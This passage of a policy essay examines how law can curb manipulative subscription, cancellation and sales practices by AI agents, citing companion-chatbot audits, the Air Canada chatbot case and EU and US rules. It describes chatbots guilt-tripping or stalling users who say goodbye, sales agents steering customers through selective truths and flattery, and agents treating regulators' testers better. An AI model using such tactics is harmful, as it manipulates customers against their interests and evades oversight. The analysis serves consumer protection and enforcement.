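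Better evidence comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. In May 2021, the Austrian privacy group noyb sent draft legal complaints to more than 500 companies whose banners made refusing harder than accepting. It gave them a month to fix the problems before filing the complaints with regulators. The companies corrected 42% of the violations in that time, but 82% of the companies still had at least one left. Noyb also noticed improvements on some sites it had not yet contacted.

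A specific threat with a short deadline changed many designs within weeks, at little cost. Noyb, a campaign group, measured its own results, and changing a cookie banner may cost a company much less than losing subscribers. Still, the contrast with Iliad's seven years suggests that the speed and likelihood of a case matter at least as much as the size of the payment.

Amazon's documents contain some evidence of deterrence too. In early 2021, before the FTC's first demand, Lindsay cited press coverage and the risk of regulatory action as reasons to revisit the designs. He also asked for a comparison with competitors' sign-up and cancellation processes. If companies set their standards by what rivals do without being penalized, a well-known case could improve practices across an industry, while a long period without one would make them worse.

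### What carries over to an AI seller

The Amazon order specifies buttons, wording and positions on a page, which is little use against an AI sales agent that writes a new pitch for each customer. Lawmakers could recover some of that control by requiring the agreement to happen outside the chat. The agent would still talk to the broadband customer, but she would accept the faster plan on a fixed page that showed the price, the contract length and an equally prominent way to refuse. A regulator could inspect that page and order changes to it. ROSCA already requires the terms to come before the billing details, which suits a fixed page, although its requirement of "text" fits awkwardly with an agent that sells by voice. A fixed page would not change the conversation that led her there, so an order would also need to set standards for results. Amazon's refunds treated low use of Prime as a sign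 that a customer had not wanted it. A regulator could similarly measure what share of the agent's customers rarely use the extra speed they pay for, and compare it with the share among customers who chose the same plan from a plain list. If the gap were large, the company would have to change the agent and repeat the test. It would also need to repeat the test after every retraining, because an agent rewarded for sales can return to its old tactics without any executive intending it. The duty to keep every screen would become a duty to keep the conversations, along with the instructions and model version that produced them.

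## Can a company be made to let customers leave?

The Amazon order covers a single membership programme. Legislatures and regulators have also tried to write general rules on cancellation, but companies have a strong incentive to make leaving difficult because they earn a lot from people who no longer want what they are paying for.

### What a forgotten subscription is worth

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, estimated how much, using data from a large payment card network on ten subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, such as when the old one expires, the service stops getting paid until the customer supplies the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, explains that the request for new details reminds many people of a subscription they had forgotten, and they cancel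 it.

For all ten services, cancellations were much more common in the month a customer's card expired than in other months, which wouldn't happen if everyone cancelled as soon as a service stopped being worth its price. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* describes a graph of subscribers whose cards changed after twelve months. The share still subscribed drops at that point, then keeps falling at its earlier pace and reaches about 35% after two years. Some of the people who dropped out may have liked the service and never got round to entering the new card number. But if there were many of them, some would probably have signed up again, and the share would have recovered.

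The researchers fitted two simple models to this jump. In one, customers forget the subscription, and in the other they remember it but find cancelling too much trouble. On average, these frictions roughly doubled sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers.

A customer doesn't have to be very careless to pay for twice as many months as she uses. Suppose she gets good use from a service for six months and then loses interest. At each monthly renewal after that, she has a one in seven chance of thinking about it and canceling. On average she will make six more payments before canceling, so the company collects twelve payments for six months of use.

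The estimate takes the initial subscribers as given, so it leaves out people who never sign up because they expect trouble leaving. The increase also varies widely around the average. In the working-paper version, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) estimate increases from inattention alone ranging from 14% to more than 200%. Inattention was higher among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

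Neither model includes a seller who argues back, but the estimates show why a company would pay for one. A customer who has remembered a forgotten subscription is about to end payments that might otherwise have continued for months.

### From the telephone agent to the AI agent

Companies used to talk customers out of leaving mostly by telephone, and paid staff according to how many callers they kept. In 2005, New York's attorney general found that the internet provider AOL gave large bonuses to employees who could "save" about half of the people who called to cancel. AOL paid $1.25 million and agreed to stop tying bonuses to a minimum number of saves. In 2014, Comcast customer Ryan Block published about eight minutes of a recorded call in which an agent kept asking why he wanted to leave and would not simply cancel his service. Comcast apologised, but an executive conceded in an internal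 memo that the agent had done much of what the company trained and paid him to do.

A typical retention conversation goes like this:

1. The customer asks to cancel, and the agent asks why.
2. The agent matches the reason to a response. Someone who finds the service too expensive gets a discount, someone who rarely uses it gets a pause, and someone with a fault gets a repair.
3. If the customer refuses, the agent moves to the next offer or describes what the customer will lose.
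4. The agent records a save or processes the cancellation.

The travel customer's AI agent followed the same steps. The biggest change is the cost. In the Javo trial, a chat cost $3.40 with a person and 6 cents with an AI. At those prices, a company that keeps one in twenty customers who try to leave pays $68 per saved customer with human staff and $1.20 with an AI. The lower cost makes it worthwhile to argue over a $5 subscription, which would make no sense at $68.

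Most published figures on how well AI agents retain customers come from firms that sell the agents. A useful trial would randomly assign customers who ask to cancel to either an AI agent or immediate cancellation, then check three months later whether those who stayed were still using the service. Without that check, customers who got a good deal and customers who gave up trying to cancel both count as retained.

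### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Better evidence comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chat records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the rate passed half in some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, much as a cancellation request does at a subscription company.

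The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, made no such attempts.

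Flourish is proof that a companion app can let people leave. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed their apps to discourage leaving, or whether their models picked up the behavior from training data or from the dramatic characters they were playing.

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

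| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("before you go…") | 15.5% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to restrain the user physically | 13.4% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
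| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic. The apps also occasionally ignored the goodbye altogether, which the experiments did not test.

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, must refer to messages, since time rose about sixfold at most. Much of the extra conversation was people trying to leave. In three quarters of the 250 continued chats that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they were leaving.

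About 43% of these participants answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Many people evidently feel some pressure from a machine, though perhaps less than from a person.

When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, people stayed out of curiosity, and the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry, which led them to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed.

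Those who read the needy or coercive replies were also much more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others and say that the company deserved to be sued. The hint made no significant difference to any of these ratings. So the tactic that held people longest also seemed to harm the company least, as Luguri and Strahilevitz found with mild dark patterns.

The researchers told participants to say goodbye, and nobody was trying to end a paid subscription. Staying for an extra minute and a half of chat is also a much smaller commitment than paying for another year of membership. Still, a retention agent could easily use the same kind of hint. It could say, "Before I close your account, there's something you should see," which contains no threat, no discount and possibly no false statement.

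### The FTC's click-to-cancel rule

The FTC has had a rule on negative options since 1973, but it covers only plans like book clubs, in which the seller announces each item and sends it unless the member declines. Agency staff estimated in 2024 that the rule covered only 25 sellers, according to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026).

In 2023, the FTC proposed a much wider rule for subscriptions sold in any medium. Before making a save offer to a customer who wanted to cancel, a company would have had to ask whether they were willing to hear it, and cancel immediately if they said no. After receiving more than 16,000 comments, the FTC dropped that requirement from the final rule, which it issued in October 2024.

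The final rule banned misrepresentations, required clear terms and separate consent to recurring charges, and required a way to cancel at least as easy as the way to join. It also barred companies from making online customers deal with a live or virtual representative, such as a chatbot, to cancel unless they had used one to sign up.

On 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply in full, a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the FTC had not done a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, which the FTC Act requires for rules with large economic effects. The court did not reject easy cancellation itself.

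The FTC started again in March 2026 by asking for comments. By its count, complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. It also revived the question it had dropped, whether making a save offer instead of promptly cancelling is unfair or deceptive. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) notes that the agency could propose a rule after reading the comments or take no further action. Dreyer and Slawe's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the FTC had announced neither a replacement nor a timetable.

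The FTC may not be in a hurry to write a new rule. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that winning court cases protects consumers more than spending years on a rule. The FTC has continued to bring cases. In October 2026 it and two states sued a contact lens retailer, partly over poorly disclosed ways to cancel automatic refills, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026). For now, the main federal standard is ROSCA's requirement of a "simple" way to stop charges, which doesn't mention save offers.

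### California and New York

About 30 states have laws on automatic renewal or cancellation. California's, whose amendments took effect in July 2025, is among the strictest. It permits save offers during an online cancellation if the option to cancel stays prominent and immediately accessible, according to Mondaq's *First Municipal Click to Cancel Rules on the Horizon*. On the telephone, before making such an offer, the company must tell customers that they can finish cancelling at any time by saying they want to cancel. If they say so, it must stop selling and process the request.

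New York State also lets a company offer a discount or benefit, or explain the effects of leaving, but the company may not use these to obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation. New York City adopted the first municipal rule of this kind, which took effect on 1 October 2026. The law firm Cobalt Law thought the city's wording on save offers looked less friendly to sellers than the state's. Streaming, telecoms, fitness and newspaper businesses feared the wording would discourage or ban such offers. In its *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) replied that the wording meant the same as the state law, and adjusted it to make that clear.

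Both New York rules therefore depend on what counts as an unreasonable delay. The city gives examples, such as hanging up on callers and misrepresenting the consequences of cancelling, but it doesn't say how many offers are too many.

The city's remedy is more original than its standard. A company that breaks the rule must refund everything it charged a customer after their first attempt to cancel, so it can't profit from stalling. If the agent obstructed the travel customer's request in March and he couldn't cancel until September, he would get six months' fees back. The city can also fine the company, starting at $525 and rising to $3,500 from the third violation, but a large company would barely notice the fines unless the city counted many violations.

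The city's rule exempts some businesses, including banks and any business operating under a local government franchise. Cable companies commonly hold such franchises, so the rule might not help the broadband customer.

### Germany's button and Britain's reminders

Germany has tried to let customers cancel without having to argue. Since July 2022, a company that lets consumers take out ongoing contracts on its website has had to provide a cancellation button there, labelled "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear. The button leads to a page that asks who the customer is and which contract they want to end, with a second button to confirm. The company must acknowledge the cancellation immediately. The cancellation button works much like the EU's later withdrawal button, but customers can use it at any point in the contract. Using it doesn't release them from a minimum term.

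The law specifies what the page between the two buttons should ask for. The list doesn't include offers to persuade customers to stay, though the law doesn't ban them. Some companies tried to restart the conversation after customers cancelled. In 2024 a court in Koblenz ruled against the telecoms company 1&1, which had told customers who cancelled online to phone and confirm.

When German consumer centres checked 840 websites in the months after the law took effect, only 273 had a button that met the requirements. If a company doesn't provide a proper button, its customers may leave at any time without notice. Like Denmark's rule on contracts from banned sales calls, this lets customers act without waiting for a regulator. But a customer who can't find the button is unlikely to know about this right.

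Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 does more for people who forget to cancel. A company must send reminders before a free trial ends and, in most cases, every six months. Customers get 14 days to cancel at the start, and another 14 when a trial becomes a paid subscription or when the contract renews for a year or more. The company must also let them leave without any step that isn't reasonably necessary, and let them do it online if they joined online. The government planned to start these rules in spring 2026, then moved the date to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

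A reminder makes the customer think about the subscription, as a replaced card does, but it doesn't change the default. A customer who reads it and puts off cancelling keeps paying. The Act's test for leaving doesn't mention save offers. An offer the customer can scroll past would probably satisfy the test, but one the customer must answer looks like an unnecessary step.

### Laws on companion chatbots

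Some American states have begun to regulate how companion chatbots hold people's attention. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a chatbot to remind users at least every three hours that it is not human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. An early draft of California's law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but legislators removed that restriction.

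A notice every three hours doesn't affect what a chatbot says when a user tries to leave after ten minutes. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, comes closer to addressing the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from feigning loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor asks to stop, which it treats as a manipulative technique. The curiosity hint, which worked best, would be harder to fit into that description. The New York and California laws exclude ordinary customer-service bots, so they normally wouldn't cover a retention agent. But legislators who wanted to cover subscriptions could copy the idea of regulating what a machine says when someone tries to leave.

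### Do save offers help customers?

Businesses argue that many people who ask to cancel would rather get a better price than leave. If the travel customer would keep his membership at half price, a rule that stops the agent from mentioning that price makes him worse off. A pause can suit someone who will be abroad for two months, and someone about to lose stored photographs or an old low tariff would want to know before cancelling. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying that subscriptions themselves can lower transaction costs and keep a service uninterrupted.

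This argument is right about some customers, but it is unclear how many. The FTC appears not to know, since it asked businesses what share of customers accept a save offer, how much money those customers save, and how much longer cancelling takes for those who refuse.

Critics can reply that a discount for people who threaten to leave depends on everyone else paying more. The company could have offered the lower price to all its members, or at least to those who never use the lounge. Instead, it offers the discount only when a member complains, so the most profitable members, those who forget their subscriptions, never hear of it.

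A good offer should also still appeal to the customer after a short delay. If the company cancelled first and then wrote that he could return at half price, he would have the same choice without having to win an argument to leave. Most subscriptions run to the end of the period the customer has paid for, so the offer could stay open until then, and he could accept it without the interruptions and lost data that businesses might cite as an objection.

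### When the customer has to talk to the agent first

Several of these rules require companies to make leaving as easy as joining, and through the same medium. This works well against a company that sells online but makes people telephone to cancel. It works less well when an AI agent signed the customer up in a chat, because the company can then offer a chat as the matching way to cancel, even though the agent that helped the customer join will resist the cancellation.

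Suppose the travel company provides no other exit online, so the customer has to persuade the agent to cancel.

| Rule | Would it allow this? |
|---|---|
| ROSCA | Unclear. A court would have to decide whether the chat was "simple" |
| The FTC's annulled 2024 rule | Only if he had joined through a representative or chatbot, and if leaving was at least as easy |
| California | Probably not if he joined online. He should have a direct link, a button or a ready-made email |
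| New York State and City | Possibly, if he had joined by chat and the agent didn't obstruct or delay him |
| Germany | No, if consumers can take out the membership on the company's website |
| United Kingdom, under the 2024 Act | Probably not, since a conversation is seldom necessary to end a contract |

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate such agents directly could choose between three simple rules. A **ban on save offers** would stop the half-price deal and the pause, even for customers who would have liked them. It would also fail to cover a lot of persuasion. None of the tactics in the companion experiments involved a discount, and an agent barred from making offers could still ask what went wrong, express disappointment or hint at something the customer hasn't seen. In the United States, companies would probably challenge a ban on truthful offers as a restriction on speech.

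A **limit of one offer** would let the customer hear about the half-price deal and then leave. It might also improve the deal, because an agent with one chance has a reason to start with its best price. But the agent could still prolong the conversation by asking ten questions before making its offer, or put a discount, a pause and a cheaper plan into the same message. The rule would need to require that the offer fit in one message and that the agent let the customer leave after any refusal.

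A **cancel button that bypasses the conversation** lets customers decide whether to listen to the agent, without restricting what it says. It is the only one of the three that also works against tactics nobody has thought of yet. The German experience suggests that many companies will hide the button or leave it out unless someone checks. The button does nothing for subscribers who have forgotten their subscription, and little for those who open the chat first and never look for it.

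### What carries over to an AI seller

A cancellation button is the best starting point, and it should appear in the chat as well as on the account page. When the travel customer typed that he wanted to cancel, the trader's software would display the button and keep it on the screen whatever the agent wrote next. The agent could make one offer, in a single message that included the price after the discount ends. If he ignored the offer and repeated his request, that would count as a cancellation, which adapts California's telephone rule to a machine that can recognise the words every time. On a voice call, where there is no button, the agent would have to explain before making its offer that repeating the request cancels the membership. New York City's refund from the first attempt would suit the chat well, because the log records the minute at which he first asked. None of this would free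 the broadband customer from the remaining months of her contract, so she depends more on the rules that apply before she agrees. The agent could also write to customers who haven't used the service for three months and ask whether they still want it, since a trader that can afford to have an agent argue with every departing customer can afford this too.

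## Does the law reach what an AI agent says, and can a regulator prove it?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto because his grandmother had died. Air Canada sells cheaper bereavement fares, and he asked the chatbot on its website how to get one. It replied that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline said it would not apply the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

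In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

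The decision binds no other court, but regulators have reached the same conclusion. The UK's CMA holds businesses responsible for what their AI agents do, and neither section 5 of the FTC Act nor the EU's directive on unfair practices makes an exception for software. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) applies the same principle to buyers, so a consumer who uses a digital assistant to make a purchase is responsible for what it does.

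A trader that buys its agent from a vendor stays responsible to its customers. In the United States, the vendor may be harder to hold responsible. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, which suggests that the agency is reluctant to punish toolmakers for what their clients might do.

Moffatt's claim was easy to prove. He had a screenshot of a false statement, and Air Canada's own website contradicted it.

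### When every sentence is true

Suppose the broadband customer mentions that she has a video job interview the next morning. The agent tells her that the faster plan "handles video calls beautifully" and that her current plan is "fine for light use". It praises her for planning ahead and offers to switch her over before the interview. It never mentions that moving the router closer to her desk might stop the freezing for free. Nothing it wrote is false, but the choice of facts, the flattery and the timing all push her towards the contract.

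US law treats a half-truth as deception if it leaves a false overall impression, for example that only a faster plan can fix the customer's calls. Silence alone usually does not count as deception. In 1984 the FTC found that International Harvester, a tractor maker, had acted unfairly but not deceptively by failing to properly warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt out when they opened the tank. So if the agent had said nothing about the router, the FTC would probably have to rely on unfairness.

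An Australian case shows that choosing which offer to highlight can be deceptive. The hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it helped people find the best price, but its algorithm gave weight to how much each booking site paid per click. Trivago's own data showed that in 66.8% of listings, the most prominent offer was more expensive than another available offer. The Federal Court found in 2020 that this misled consumers, and in 2022 it imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million. The regulator could compare an advertised promise with actual prices, but the broadband company made no such promise, and no single number establishes which plan suits the customer.

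To show unfairness, the FTC could add up many losses of $180, but it would also have to show that customers could not reasonably have avoided them, which is harder. The company would answer that its other plans were one click away. The FTC could reply that people can't avoid steering they don't notice, and most readers in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues didn't notice it. This reply is fairly strong when the agent has run a line check and asked about the household, because a customer who thinks she has received a diagnosis has less reason to look elsewhere. But no US court seems to have accepted that argument for truthful sales talk by an AI.

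The EU rule on undue influence applies only where there is pressure. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 on Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company whose customers had to sign their contracts while a courier waited. It held that this was not aggressive in itself if customers had been able to read the terms beforehand, but could become aggressive if the courier added pressure, such as by warning that the terms might be worse later. An agent that compliments a customer applies less pressure than a courier on the doorstep. The case for undue influence would be much stronger if the agent told her that she had to decide before the interview or lose the offer.

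The directive's general ban fits the broadband chat better because it doesn't require pressure, only a lapse in professional care and a likely distortion of the customer's decision. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a position paper from the federation of European consumer groups, notes that the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. The ruling helps, but BEUC points out that national courts still have to decide what professional care requires online.

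### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation by AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For the main ban to apply, an enforcer must establish each of these points:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
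3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes the broadband customer's $180. The harm could be significant enough if an agent persuaded someone with heavy debts to take out another loan, or kept a compulsive gambler depositing money. Under the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Act leaves smaller losses to the directive on unfair practices, which does not require significant harm.

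Under the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, the AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover techniques a system picked up in training, even if nobody intended them. The ban could therefore apply to a company whose agent learned to manipulate from sales records, but only when the consequences are serious. A company that took proper steps to prevent such behaviour would have a better defence.

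### From one screen to many conversations

Any of these rules needs evidence, and a conversation supplies it less readily than a web page.

1. Everyone who gets the same version of a page sees the same words, so one screenshot proves what thousands of people saw. An AI sales agent writes a new conversation for each customer, and a transcript proves only what it told her.
2. A single transcript rarely proves steering. A customer whose calls freeze may well need a faster plan, and an honest adviser could have given the same recommendation.
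3. Steering may become visible only across many chats, for example if the agent recommends the faster plan to nearly everyone. Even then, an enforcer needs to know how often a fair adviser would recommend it.
4. The customer cannot see the other chats. BEUC gives the similar example of a website that says demand for a product is high. A shopper can take a screenshot of the message but has no way to check whether it is true.
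5. The trader may have no document that orders the steering. Amazon's executives discussed their sign-up pages in writing, but an agent trained on successful sales can learn to belittle the cheaper plan without an instruction.

The missing document affects penalties more than liability. Neither section 5 nor the EU directive generally requires proof that the trader meant to mislead or pressure anyone. But US civil penalties often depend on what a company knew, and a company that never measured its agent's effects can say it didn't know about them. An enforcer that can prove the effects directly could get an order to stop, and the company could not claim ignorance in a later case.

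### Records a regulator could ask for

The agent's system instructions are the easiest evidence to examine. An instruction to promote one plan and hide the reason would almost be enough to prove a case. A regulator needs every dated version, since a company can rewrite the instructions in seconds. Instructions with nothing improper in them are weak evidence that the agent behaved properly, because it may have learned its tactics in training.

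Training records can fill part of that gap. The regulator would ask what the company counted as success, which replies it marked as good or bad, and what its tests showed before release. If the training rewarded any upgrade within 24 hours and subtracted nothing for customers who later cancelled, the records would show that the company had rewarded sales whether or not the customer benefited. The vendor may hold these records, so the trader's contract should secure access to them.

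Conversation logs record what the agent did. An enforcer could have language models label them, as Salvi and colleagues did, and count how often the agent attaches warnings to the cheap plan and to the expensive one. But a count can't establish that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

A regulator also needs the company to have kept logs of the conversations. The US Telemarketing Sales Rule makes sellers keep a copy of every substantially different sales script for five years. That works for people who read from scripts, but an AI agent in effect produces a new script in each conversation. EU investment firms already record many client calls and generally keep the recordings for five years, so keeping whole conversations is feasible. The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and most sales agents are not in that category. Because customers tell chatbots private things, a rule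 on logs should also limit who can read them and set a deadline for deleting them.

A regulator can make test purchases without the trader's cooperation. It could write 200 versions of a chat in which the customer's current plan clearly meets her needs, and have testers or language models play the customer. If the agent recommended a faster plan in 150 of them, the rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The testers could then change one fact, for example by saying the customer recently lost her job, to see whether the agent presses harder.

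These tests measure what the agent recommends, not what real people buy. A company might also recognise the testers and treat them better, as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A regulator can check for this by comparing its test chats with a random sample of logs.

### A randomised comparison

The best evidence of effect would come from an experiment on real customers. Software would randomly assign each customer who reports slow video to the ordinary sales agent or a neutral one. Both agents would use the same model, line check and list of plans. The neutral agent would have no sales target in its training or instructions, and would describe every suitable fix evenly, including the free ones.

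How many customers this takes depends on the size of the effect. Call the share who upgrade with the neutral agent *p*₁ and the share who upgrade with the sales agent *p*₂. The usual approximation for the number of customers in each group is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The multiplier 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Suppose 20% of customers upgrade with the neutral agent.

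| Share who upgrade with the sales agent | Customers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 22% | About 6,500 |
| 25% | About 1,090 |
| 30% | About 290 |
| 40% | About 80 |

A large broadband company could probably fill two groups of 1,100 within days. But a higher upgrade rate wouldn't prove harm, because a good seller also tells people about products they need. The company should therefore check three months later whether customers used the extra speed. Here is one invented result:

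| Outcome | Neutral agent (1,100 customers) | Sales agent (1,100 customers) |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded | 220 | 330 |
| Upgraded but never used more speed than the old plan offered | 50 | 150 |
| Kept the old plan and still had freezing calls | 90 | 80 |

The sales agent produced 110 more upgrades. Ten fewer customers were left with freezing calls, but 100 more will each pay $180 for speed they don't use. Needless upgrades therefore rose by 9.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. If 100,000 customers a year reported slow video, the extra needless upgrades would cost them about $1.6 million.

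If needless upgrades had risen only from 50 to 60, most of the extra buyers would have used what they bought, and the company would have a good defence. The comparison counts everyone assigned to each agent, not just the buyers, because an agent that talked many more people into upgrading would have a different kind of customer among its buyers.

The main weakness is the neutral agent. Somebody has to decide which plans are suitable and in what order to list them, and even a plain list favours whichever plan comes first. A company could also make its neutral agent clumsy so that the sales agent looked helpful by comparison. Using the same model for both limits this, and the regulator could approve the neutral agent's instructions. The result would also be an average, so it could hide serious harm to a small group, such as customers over 80, unless the company tested enough of them.

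The experiment would measure the injury and the benefits, which the US unfairness test weighs against each other. It would also show whether an agent changes decisions, which also matters under the EU rules. An enforcer would still need to read the conversations to establish that the agent applied pressure or that customers could not have protected themselves.

Cost is a weak objection to measuring what customers get out of an agent when the company already experiments on them. The Javo trial was such an experiment, run to find out how much an agent sold. Measuring what the customers got out of it would mostly mean recording different outcomes and waiting longer for them.

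### What the EU's new proposal would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive on unfair practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the existing bans and add rules on dark patterns, subscriptions, personalised offers and AI agents.

Article 10 is one of the two parts that matter most for AI sellers. It would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that other consumer law governs (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The new ban would cover the broadband company's own website.

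A chat window is plainly part of a website, but it is less certain that a sentence the model writes for one customer counts as "operating" an interface. If a court ruled that it doesn't, that would leave a large gap, because a chat agent influences customers through words where other interfaces use buttons and colours. A sales agent on the telephone might fall outside Article 10, though the general ban on unfair practices would still apply.

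Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal also has a blacklist of 62 practices that are always unfair, ten of them dark patterns. These include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Another item would ban repeatedly prompting users to reconsider a choice, as many retention chats do. The travel customer's agent offered a pause after he declined the discount, and it might break such a rule if it kept prompting him.

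The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without a new law, which would help if researchers found a harmful conversational tactic, such as hinting at unseen benefits when someone tries to leave. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices that aren't digital. They leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough against AI agents.

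Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains how Article 26 would work. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the agent's provider were paid for proposing a contract, or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm purchases. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. The disclosure duty is meant to stop a shopper's assistant from becoming a "double agent".

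William Fry's lawyers read Article 26 as covering a retailer's own shopping assistant. The preamble gives a merchant's product preferences as one example of a conflict, so an instruction to favour the faster plan might have to be disclosed. But the article applies only to software that can take actions with legal effects for its user. If the broadband company's agent only talked, and the customer then signed up on an ordinary web page, the company could argue that Article 26 did not apply. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where bad advice can cost people the most.

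The maximum national fine would be at least 4% of turnover in cross-border cases, and the Commission could impose up to 6% in cases it handled itself. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The figure includes the value of lost time and covers the whole package, so it is of little use for estimating the harm prevented from AI sellers. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do.

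Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they are unlikely to bind traders before 2028.

### Who should have to prove it?

BEUC proposes that once a consumer presents indications of an unfair practice, the business should have to prove that it complied. At present, the EU directive lets courts make a trader prove a factual claim, such as a health benefit, but this does not extend to other unfair practices. BEUC also proposes that if an authority or court has found a practice illegal in a final decision, later courts in the same country would have to treat it as unfair. In claims for compensation, they would also presume that the practice had caused the harm.

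This makes sense for AI agents because the trader holds the logs and could run the experiment cheaply, while the customer can do neither. The recently revised EU law on defective products eases the burden of proof for technically complex products, for much the same reason. BEUC would also make fairness by design part of a business's professional duty, which could include testing how interfaces affect people's behaviour. It would extend that duty to the firms that supply the interfaces.

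A company could have to defend itself against every customer who regretted a purchase if too little evidence counts as an indication. One disappointing transcript should not be enough, since an honest adviser could have produced it too. A set of test purchases that all ended with the same expensive plan would be a fairer trigger, and consumer groups could afford to collect them.

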